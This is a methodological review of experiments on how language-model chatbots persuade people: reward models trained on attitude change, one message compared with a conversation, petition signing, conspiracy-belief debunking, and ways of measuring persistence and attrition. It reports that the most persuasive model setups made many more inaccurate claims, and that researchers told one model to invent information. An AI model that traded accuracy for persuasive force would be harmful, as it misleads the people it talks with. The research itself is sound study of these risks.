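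Simulated people can give realistic answers even when the simulation misestimates an intervention's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. Three small language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as standard regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on climate-friendly action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

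Action was the hardest outcome for the models to predict. Belief in climate change and action on it were barely related among the real participants (a correlation of 0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in the simulated answers, even with the basic prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally shrank, as they should, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. Larger models may do better, but a simulated smoker's agreement with an antismoking message is still poor evidence that real smokers will quit.

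### A model trained on measured change

All of these models relied on what they had learned about people from general training, sometimes with a few examples in the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained a model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade real people. The model, another copy of GPT-4o, learned to predict the person's change in attitude from the conversation up to a given point. They used it as a reward model, which scores another model's possible outputs so that the best one can be used. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

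Hackenburg and colleagues then tested the scores directly by randomly assigning new participants to a chatbot with or without the reward model. With open models, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to the immediate effect, and the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9. With the leading companies' models, it made no detectable difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

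This is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, because real people moved further when the reward model chose the replies. But the reward model learned only from answers that people gave straight after talking, so it couldn't learn which arguments last. Of the two invented chatbots in the earlier example, it would favour B, which moved people further at first but had the smaller effect after three months. The one-month follow-up doesn't show whether the effect of the replies it chose lasts, because that follow-up was part of the first experiment, before Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model.

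No published study appears to have tested automated scores from judges, simulated listeners or reward models against delayed effects. Researchers could in principle train a reward model on answers collected at a follow-up, but they would need a great many conversations, because some people don't come back and the effects that remain are smaller and harder to tell from noise. Asking a simulated listener to predict its opinion in a month would not replace a follow-up, because the answer would be a guess about forgetting as well as persuasion.

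## One message compared with a conversation

Panels and model judges usually score a single text, but a chatbot can write several and respond to what the person types. To measure how much this adds to persuasion, researchers can randomly assign people either to read one message or to talk with the model that wrote it, then ask for their views immediately afterward. The results of these experiments appear to conflict on whether conversation helps at all, though less so when they are converted to the same scale.

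### The British experiments of 2025

Hackenburg and colleagues made the largest comparison as part of three British experiments with 76,977 participants. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, from a tiny version of the open model Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. For each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

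In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the message for about 1,500 people in the first experiment, and GPT-4.5 wrote it for about 900 in the third. Conversation persuaded people more than the message did, by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these differences as gains of 41% and 52% over the messages' effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points. The 41% doesn't match the other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, probably because the 6.1 comes only from people who also answered the follow-up a month later. By then, conversation had lost nearly all of its lead.

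A lead of 3 pp is about as large as the gap between two versions of the same model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 pp further than the August 2024 version. The two are probably the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage. Ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp. The messages take about a minute to read and had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

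### More claims, fewer of them true

Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Models told to do this had an average effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to moral values did worse than this plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before making an argument.

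Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They counted the claims with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Strategies that produced more claims also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Participants' reports of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

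This is good evidence that information matters, but how much is uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The software also randomized the strategies, not the number of claims, and a model that has to supply evidence will change its tone and structure too. The results for the reward model described earlier suggest that something besides the number of claims affects persuasion. With open models, it increased persuasion by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those would account for about a third of a percentage point.

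The extra claims were less reliable. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers'. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 78% with the other strategies and 62% when it had to supply information. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

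Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told the open model Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. But that increase is small, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

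### Dialogue or more text

People who talked with GPT-4.5 read about seven messages from it, and those who talked with GPT-4o read about nine, while those in the reading group saw one. The people who talked also spent longer on the issue, put their own position into words and could raise objections. Any of these differences could explain the extra 3 percentage points.

More claims probably explain some of the 2.94 pp gap. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 pp each would add about 1.7 pp even compared with a message that contained none. Since that is less than the full gap, dialogue itself may also help. This calculation is rough because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model. Dialogue with less content also seems to persuade less, as with the restricted AI in the 2026 comparison with human debaters.

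A cleaner experiment would pair participants, so that one talked with the chatbot and the other read everything it had written to their partner, as one long text. If the readers' views changed as much as their partners' did, the back-and-forth would add no persuasive effect beyond that of the text. The British experiments did not include a group of such readers.

### Six turns about immigration and schools

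*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two American experiments from May 2024 in which conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. One had 1,862 participants and was about immigration. The other had 1,819 and was about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view.

Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, occupation, party and other characteristics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. A fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

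The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the interview about immigration had no significant effect. The researchers had expected the generic message to do worst and the interview to do best. They drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about the arguments, which a conversation ought to make them do.

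The interview's poor result fits the British findings on information. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so participants heard little they had not brought up themselves. Deep canvassing, which also begins with the other person's views, did badly in Britain too.

The equal effects of the message and the direct conversation are harder to reconcile with the British results, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The American researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp. If a message moves people by 3 pp and a conversation moves them 41% to 52% more, the difference is only 1.2 to 1.6 pp, which the experiments could easily have missed. But the experiments are evidence against a difference of 3 pp, the absolute difference in Britain.

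It is less clear why everything had a smaller effect in the American experiments. Arguing against people's existing views can't be the reason, because British participants who began by disagreeing moved further than the rest, by 15.2 pp on average. GPT-4 is an older model, and for the direct conversation it was told to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which probably meant it used fewer facts. Many Americans had also heard the arguments about immigration before.

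Participants rated how persuasive their message or conversation had felt. The article reports results for attitudes and voting intentions but not for these ratings, which could have shown whether people find a conversation more convincing than a message even when it changes their views no more than the message does.

Conversation did have an advantage on another measure, which was whether participants thought people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. Only the conversations about schools significantly improved these opinions, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in them. Researchers who measured only this outcome would have concluded that conversation works better than a message, at least on that issue.

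### One reply to a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand had shown in earlier work that talking with an AI can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they tested which parts of the conversation are necessary for this effect. Participants named a theory they believed and explained why. A language model condensed the answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

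In the second of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, 903 people discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, read a single reply from it, or chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Confidence in the theory fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single reply and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the single reply had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. Further exchanges may therefore have contributed anywhere from none to about two-fifths of the conversation's effect.

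Dropout makes the comparison slightly less certain. About 5% of people left during or after the conversation without giving a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who read the reply. If the people who left were those the chatbot hadn't convinced, the results overstate the conversation's effect. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved, the conversation still had a larger effect than the reply, 12.5 points compared with 10.3, but the difference was smaller than before.

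In their first experiment, with 1,290 participants and GPT-4, the researchers removed other features of the conversation one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation, by 11.6 when they told GPT-4 to inform rather than persuade, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. It fell by only 3.8 points when GPT-4 used no facts or reasoned arguments.

Another version had GPT-4 keep its replies as short as possible. This cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its factual claims from about 26 to 18, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse than the standard conversation to 6.9 points better, so any loss was probably small.

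That result limits how far the British finding about information density applies. Facts were essential, but apparently a third of them weren't needed. Someone who has just explained why she thinks the moon landings were faked may need only the two or three facts that answer her reasons, and further claims may add little. In a political conversation, the model often has no single reason to answer, so covering more points could help more.

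### The same results on one scale

"41% more persuasive" and "79% of the effect" sound like opposite findings, but if a message has 79% of a conversation's effect, the conversation moves people 27% further. The results look more alike with both effects measured against a control group:

| Experiment | One message | Conversation | Message as a share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 8.8 pp | 69% |
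| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp | 66% |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 points | 13.1 points | 79% |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, GPT-4 | about 2.5 to 4 pp | about 2.5 to 4 pp | no clear difference |

The interval around the 79% easily includes both British figures, so there may be no real difference to explain. If there is one, the first explanation to check is message length. The British messages had 200 words. In the first conspiracy experiment, a single reply from GPT-4 averaged about 400 words, and if GPT-5.2 wrote at similar length in the second, its readers got about twice as much argument as the British readers did.

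"Tailored" also means different things in these experiments. Every reply about a conspiracy theory responded to reasons the reader had just typed. In the first British experiment, the model received the reader's explanation of her view for only about half of the messages. In the American experiments, it received her age and party but not her reasons, and such characteristics are a poor guide to what someone would say in reply.

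The subject matters too. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so one good piece of evidence can make it much less likely. A view on immigration also depends on what a person values, so a persuader may need several turns to find an argument that person cares about.

### Pooling studies that measured different things

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average the two were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 SD, but the results varied much more between studies than chance would produce.

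Hölbling and colleagues then found that conversation design alone didn't explain the variation. Relative to people, the models did 0.05 SD worse with single messages than in conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers also accounted for the model and the topic, the difference grew to 0.49 SD and became highly significant.

The larger figure is very fragile, as Hölbling and colleagues warn, because their analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points. The studies also overlap too little to isolate the effect of format. Every study of Claude used conversations, and every study of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but the conversations were about politics and the single messages were about health. No two estimates differ only in format, so the analysis has to assume that model, topic and format each add a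 fixed amount to the result.

In most of the conversation studies, the human persuaders also held conversations, so the analysis measures whether a model's advantage over people is larger in conversation. Even a reliable figure would not show whether the same model persuades more in conversation than with a single message. If conversation increased the persuasive effect of both the model and the human by 3 percentage points, the difference between them would stay the same.

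The outcomes were just as mixed. Eight of the 12 estimates measure attitudes or support for a policy, one measures what people intended to do, and one measures whether they went along with a persuader's answers in a quiz. The other two are ratings of how effective vaccination messages seemed, and such ratings are a poor guide to which message changes more minds. Both ratings come from single messages, while the quiz, the only measure of behaviour, comes from a conversation. If models do better on ratings than on behaviour, or the reverse, a difference between measures could look like a difference between formats.

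### Opinions and signatures

Different measures can give very different results even within a single experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults for their opinions and gave them the chance to act. After a conversation about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, participants could sign it on a separate page with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

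The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization behind the petition 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 8 pence. In the second, the share who directed a 25 pence donation to it rose by 6.1 percentage points, and average support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

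Hackenburg and colleagues then compared conditions to see whether the ones that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second had eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

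These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. Chance errors in the estimated effects also push such correlations towards zero, and the strategies raised the signing rate by fairly similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points.

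The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other instructions, but it didn't raise the signing rate any more than they did (12 percentage points against 13). In the second, the same strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The AI gained the most signatures when it could combine all the other strategies, and the next most when it had people plan when and how they would act.

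Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The same ratings were weakly and negatively correlated with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). A team that picked its chatbot using these ratings would therefore have chosen well for changing opinions, but no better than chance for collecting signatures.

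One reason is that the changes in opinion and the extra signatures came mostly from different people. The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition before, and raised signing mainly among those who had. Someone who already wants to end the caging of pigs doesn't need more facts about it, but she may never have signed anything. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had failed to rise because they were already near the top of the scale, but this didn't explain the pattern.

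Suppose chatbot A moves a hundred opponents of a petition one step closer to supporting it but gets no signatures, while chatbot B changes no opinions but gets 20 of a hundred supporters to sign. B would appear harmless in a test that measured only attitudes, and so would A in a test that counted only signatures. Missing B's effect may be the more serious mistake for a safety test, because a campaign can win a close vote by getting its existing supporters to turn out.

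Conversation's lead of about 3 pp over a single message may not carry over to what people do. The British experiments of 2025 measured only attitudes, and conversation's advantage in them appears to come partly from the additional information it carries. In the petition experiments, additional information changed opinions without bringing in more signatures. Everyone in those experiments had a conversation, so they don't show whether a single message would have collected as many signatures. Signing a petition during a paid survey is also easier than voting, getting vaccinated or changing a diet, which people usually have to do on a later day.

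## How persistence and decay are measured

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots end a few minutes after the conversation, when it is hard to tell whether the person has learned something or the arguments are just fresh in her mind. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt raised the same question about party cues, which tell people where their party stands on a policy. To answer it, researchers have to contact the same people again after a delay.

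### From the first survey to the follow-up

A follow-up study begins like any other persuasion experiment, with participants giving ratings before and right after the conversation. Researchers then wait before asking for the ratings again. After only a few days, people may still remember which number they chose, but after half a year, many will have stopped answering surveys.

After the delay, the researchers invite everyone back, including the control group and anyone who abandoned the conversation, and ask the same question in the same words. Ideally they have preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan before collecting the data, because a follow-up gives them many outcomes and adjustments to choose from, and some will produce a significant result by luck.

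The main result is the intention-to-treat estimate:

delayed effect = mean follow-up attitude of people assigned to persuasion − mean follow-up attitude of people assigned to the control group

Someone who closed the chat after one message still counts as a member of the chatbot group. The control group also includes people who would have quit early, but nobody knows who they are. If the researchers removed those who quit early from only the chatbot group, the two groups would no longer be alike.

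### The retained share

The retained share is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, and both must come from the people who returned. In this invented study, 2,000 people take part and 1,200 come back a month later:

| Group | Mean before | Mean right after | Mean one month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, returned (600) | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Neutral chat, returned (600) | 40 | 42 | 43 |
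| Chatbot, did not return (400) | 40 | 47 | unknown |
| Neutral chat, did not return (400) | 40 | 42 | unknown |

Among those who returned, the immediate effect is 10 points and the delayed effect is 4, so the retained share is 40%. Among all 2,000 participants, the immediate effect is only 8 points, because the chatbot had less effect on the people who did not return. A researcher who divided 4 by 8 would wrongly report a retained share of 50%.

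Published comparisons sometimes mix samples in this way. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a chatbot corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. The original article compared the immediate effect among all 375 participants with later effects among the 311 who had answered every time. The mismatch made little difference here, since the immediate effect was 36.6 points in the full sample and 34.7 among the 311.

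The retained share becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is small. Suppose each estimated effect could easily be off by 1.5 points. With an immediate effect of 10 and a delayed effect of 4, an error of that size in the immediate effect changes the retained share from 40% to 35% or 47%. With an immediate effect of 2 and a delayed effect of 1, the same error changes it from 50% to 29% or 200%. If chance pushes the estimated immediate effect below zero, the retained share is negative and can't be interpreted.

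A trivial effect can also have a high retained share. A message that moves people by 1 point and retains 90% of that effect has a delayed effect of 0.9 points, while a conversation that moves them by 12 points and retains 20% has a delayed effect of 2.4 points. Researchers should therefore report the delayed effect alongside the retained share.

### After two shootings

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. As in *Just the Facts*, participants rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of their own theory. Half then chatted with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the attack. A quarter read a list of 15 facts,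 and a quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The researchers analysed only participants who held a conspiratorial view, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 6.95 points after the Trump shooting and 7.48 after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered confidence by 5.60 and 6.48 points.

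Costello and colleagues followed the intention-to-treat rule closely and counted anyone who quit before the final rating as unmoved. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the chatbot wrongly denied that the killing had happened, since its training had ended before then. They kept those participants in the analysis because excluding them would have removed people only from the chatbot group.

In both follow-ups, the researchers asked about a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about that incident. Relative to the two control groups combined, the earlier conversation had roughly halved the odds that they thought only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52) and the odds that they thought most people would never learn it (0.48).

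The Kirk follow-up had 872 participants and took place about a month after the experiment, following a mass shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The intention-to-treat estimate for conspiracy beliefs about the attack was −0.46 points, with a 95% interval from −3.30 to 2.37 (p = 0.75). If the conversation had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large three times in four. The estimate for general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small hidden groups control world politics, was −3.33 points (p = 0.044), which is only just significant and is one of two main outcomes.

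The retained share can't be calculated for either experiment, because the researchers never asked again about the original shootings. The follow-ups test whether talking someone out of one theory makes them more sceptical of the next. A participant could have gone back to believing the theory about Kirk's death while doubting the one about the church, or could still reject the first theory but believe the second.

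### The persistence regression

The Kirk follow-up also used a different kind of analysis, which Lin and colleagues had developed for their American election experiment. A persistence regression relates each person's change at follow-up to the change she showed right after the conversation:

(view at follow-up − view before) = b₀ + b₁ × (view right after − view before) + b₂ × view before + error

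The important coefficient is b₁, which measures how much of the immediate change lasts. A value of 1 would mean all of it and 0 none. If two people both start at 40, and one is at 60 and the other at 50 right after the conversation, a b₁ of 0.3 means the regression predicts that they will be 3 points apart at follow-up.

The persistence coefficient offers more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect that exists. A comparison of groups at follow-up includes many people whom the chatbot never moved, and they add noise but no information about persistence. In their election follow-up, for example, Lin and colleagues found a clear persistence coefficient but no significant difference in candidate preference between the groups.

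The researchers tested the method on simulated data, using 400 combinations of sample size, initial effect, variation and persistence, with 1,000 runs of each. The persistence coefficient was significant in 85% of the combinations, while the comparison of groups at follow-up was significant in 41%. On average, the coefficient matched the fraction of the effect they had programmed to last.

The simulated people, however, were much simpler than real ones. Each received a starting view and a personal treatment effect, and their view right after the conversation was exactly the sum of the two, with no error from misclicks or second thoughts. The simulations therefore show that the method works when the conversation causes all of the immediate change and the survey measures it perfectly, but not what happens when some of the apparent change is measurement error.

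That matters because error alone can produce a positive coefficient. Suppose a man's view is steady at 60, but before the conversation he carelessly clicks 50. Right afterwards he clicks 60, and a month later he clicks 60 again. In the data he has moved 10 points and kept all 10, though he never changed his mind. If nobody's view changes and every answer is equally noisy, the expected coefficient is:

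b₁ = reliability ÷ (1 + reliability)

With a reliability of 0.8, the coefficient is 0.44 even if the chatbot has persuaded no one. Real changes reduce this bias but don't remove it. If real changes vary from person to person as much as the error in a single answer does, and none of them last, the coefficient is still 0.29. Averaging several questions reduces the error, and the main analysis of the Kirk follow-up averaged three.

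Even with perfect measurement, the coefficient would not be a causal effect, because people were randomly assigned to talk with the chatbot, not to change their views by a given amount. Those who moved a lot may differ from those who didn't in ways that also affect their later answers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They argue that a confounder is unlikely because it would have to affect answers right after the conversation and at follow-up but not before it, and only about eight minutes separate the first two answers. This is a reasonable defence against outside events, but not against a careless first answer, which can make someone seem to have changed their mind however short the gap.

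Nai and Vargiu (2025), who peer-reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reported that the code reproduced the main results. But they said they weren't comfortable fully evaluating the simulation-based modelling, and suggested that a statistical expert look at it.

In the Kirk follow-up, the coefficient was 0.12 for beliefs about the church attack and 0.19 for general conspiracy beliefs, both significant. These later beliefs were about topics other than Kirk's death, so the coefficients don't measure how much of the original change lasted. A coefficient of 0.12 means that if two people started with the same belief about Kirk's death and one person's fell by 10 points more, that person later scored about 1.2 points lower on belief about the church attack.

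The coefficients were at least as large in the control groups, 0.26 and 0.20, although the estimates are imprecise. Costello and colleagues expected something like this, because they think any change of mind should partly last, whatever caused it. Measurement error would also produce this pattern. A generally suspicious person who mistakenly gives too low a rating at first will appear to become more conspiratorial during a chat about cats, and will later be suspicious of the church attack as well.

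A mediation analysis combines the regression with the random assignment. It splits the difference between the groups at follow-up into an indirect effect, which runs through the immediate change, and a direct effect, which covers everything else:

indirect effect = immediate effect × relation between the immediate and later views

For the 851 people with all three measurements, Costello and colleagues estimated:

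| Belief at follow-up | Total effect | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church attack | −0.17 | −0.78 | +0.61 |
| General conspiracy beliefs | −2.49 | −1.16 | −1.33 |

Only the indirect effects are significant. The totals differ slightly from the main estimates because the sample is smaller and the adjustment for starting beliefs is different. For the church attack, the indirect and direct effects nearly cancel. The indirect effect alone would suggest that the conversation had made people more sceptical, but the randomized groups barely differ. Random assignment supports the total and the immediate effect, but not the link from the immediate view to the later one, so the indirect effect depends on the same assumption as the persistence regression. Costello and colleagues call the persistence results only suggestive.

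### People who do not come back

The invented study lost the same number of people from each group. Differential attrition, which is dropout that differs between the groups, is a more serious danger. If people whom the chatbot annoyed refuse the second survey, those who remain in the group it tried to persuade will look more convinced than the full group was.

Even if the chatbot and control groups return for a follow-up at similar rates, the people who return may have been persuaded more than those who don't. In the Trump experiment, 58.7% of the chatbot group and 58.1% of the control groups came back, but the immediate effect had been 9.13 points among people who later returned and 4.63 among those who didn't. This difference could be chance (p = 0.135), but if it is real, a follow-up would overstate the lasting effect.

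Return rates in the Kirk experiment were 85.7% and 81.6%, so Costello and colleagues reweighted the people who returned. They estimated each person's probability of returning from beliefs, age, education, party and other characteristics, then gave more weight to people who resembled those who had stayed away. Someone with a 50% chance of returning counts twice, once for herself and once for a similar person who is missing. With these weights, the estimate for general conspiracy beliefs shrank from −3.33 to −2.34 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16), so the one positive result from the randomized comparison is fragile. The persistence coefficients hardly changed.

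Weighting can make up for people who drop out only if similar people return. In the Trump experiment, 27 believers quit before giving their final ratings, 24 of them in the chatbot group, and none returned for the follow-up. They may be the people the chatbot irritated most, and nobody in the follow-up can represent them.

Lee bounds give a range for the effect without requiring a guess about who is missing. If the conversation made some people more willing to return, then about 4.7% of those who returned in the Kirk chatbot group would not have returned had they been controls. Because nobody knows which people these were, the researchers calculated the effect twice, first without the 4.7% who gave the most conspiratorial answers and then without the 4.7% who gave the least conspiratorial ones. The effect among people who would have returned from either group lies between the two results,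 −5.72 and −1.06 points, provided that the conversation made nobody less willing to return. But accounting for sampling error widened the range to between −9.66 and 3.01 points.

For the persistence regression, Lin and colleagues assume that everyone who missed the follow-up went back to their starting view. The same assumption lowered the Kirk coefficients only slightly, from 0.117 to 0.113 and from 0.194 to 0.179. It is cautious but not the worst case, since some of the missing people might have ended up more opposed to the chatbot's position than they were at the start.

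### What participants take away from the first session

Researchers usually end an experiment with a debriefing that explains its purpose. If the chatbot made false claims or argued for one side, they may also correct the claims or tell participants that it had instructions to persuade them. A follow-up then measures the combined remaining effect of the conversation and the correction, so the delayed effect will probably look too small. Costello and colleagues also debriefed participants at the end of the first session, but explaining a debunking study is less likely to undo its effect and might even reinforce it.

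Researchers can postpone the full debriefing until after the follow-up, if their ethics board agrees, or randomly vary when participants receive it and compare the results. Postponing the debriefing may leave participants believing something false for weeks.

Participants who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent, even if the arguments no longer influence them, which makes the effect look more durable than it is. Longer delays reduce this problem, as do sliders with 101 positions instead of five labelled steps. Researchers can also skip the immediate question for a random subset of participants, who then have no earlier answer to repeat. The follow-ups about later shootings largely avoided the problem because nobody had rated those events before.

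A wish to please the researchers, by contrast, can make persistence look lower than it is. Suppose that 3 points of a 10-point immediate effect are politeness. A month later the politeness has gone, but 3 points of real change remain. Measured retention is 30%, although 3 of the 7 points of real change, or 43%, have lasted. Costello and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little sign of such behaviour in anonymous online experiments, and they doubt that anyone would remember what the researchers wanted after a month or two. Their case is plausible, but an invitation that mentions the earlier chatbot study could remind people. It is safer to present the follow-up as an ordinary survey and put the important question among several unrelated ones.

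### A control group that catches up

An effect can shrink even when nobody in the persuaded group changes back, as it did for chatbot A in the earlier example. News, friends or a web search may gradually move the control group towards the view the chatbot argued for.

Something like this happened in the experiment on psychology misconceptions, where the chatbot's effect compared with a neutral conversation fell from 36.6 to 20.8 points over two months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that belief in the misconception rose by 6.0 points in the chatbot group and fell by 9.8 in the control group, so the control group's decline accounted for about 62% of the loss. Part of that decline may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked the misconception that each person believed most strongly.

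The 62% also depends on which participants returned. After two months, 88% of the chatbot group returned but only 80% of the control group. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues assumed that the missing control participants believed the misconception 30 points more strongly than their model predicted, the control group's share of the loss fell to 39%, or to 53% if they kept every imputed answer within the scale.

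A retained share of 57% (20.8 out of 36.6) is correct here, but it doesn't mean that people forgot 43% of what they had learned. The entire loss matters to someone deciding whether the conversation is worth paying for, because much of the improvement would have happened without it, but the 6-point rebound is more informative for studying memory. Researchers should report how each group changed as well as the difference between them.

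### Too few people to see what is left

Both the effect and the sample usually shrink between the two surveys. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points. If only a quarter of that effect remains (2.5 points), the same chance requires about 1,600 people per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

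The smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error. For general conspiracy beliefs in the Kirk follow-up, that is 4.6 points. An earlier, larger study of established conspiracy theories found a reduction of about 2.5 points in such beliefs. If the true effect was the same size in the Kirk follow-up, the follow-up had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Its non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that nothing carried over.

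Low power also makes it easy to mistake a noisy effect for one that has faded. The misconceptions experiment had a third group, which read a textbook-style passage. Among people who answered every time, the chatbot's lead over the passage barely shrank, from 8.7 points immediately afterward to 8.1 after two months. The original article nevertheless described the later difference as no longer statistically reliable.

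The proper test of decay is whether the effect itself changed. For the misconceptions experiment, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's lead over the passage had narrowed by 1.6 points. The interval ran from −5.1 to 8.2, so the lead may have grown, stayed the same or mostly disappeared.

### Why two measurements do not give a curve

An immediate effect and one delayed effect fix two points, and very different curves can pass through both. If an effect is 10 points at first and 4 points after a month, each of these curves fits perfectly:

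| How the effect declines | After one week | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of points each day | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| The same percentage each day | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Quickly at first, then ever more slowly | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Down to 4 within days, then no further | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Which of these curves is right matters a great deal to a campaign planning for an election three months away. Calculating a "half-life" from two measurements means assuming the second curve, which gives about 23 days, but if the last curve is right, the effect never halves again.

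A third measurement helps show the shape of the decay, but only if it is precise. In the misconceptions experiment, the effect after ten days was 29.6 points, with an interval from 22.4 to 36.9. A straight line between the first and last measurements predicts about 34 points at that time, and a constant percentage loss predicts about 33. Both predictions fall within that interval, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. Researchers need several follow-ups to find the shape, preferably early ones, when the curves differ most. If repeated questioning might affect people's views, they can randomly assign participants to different delays and contact each person only once.

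### When an effect seems to grow

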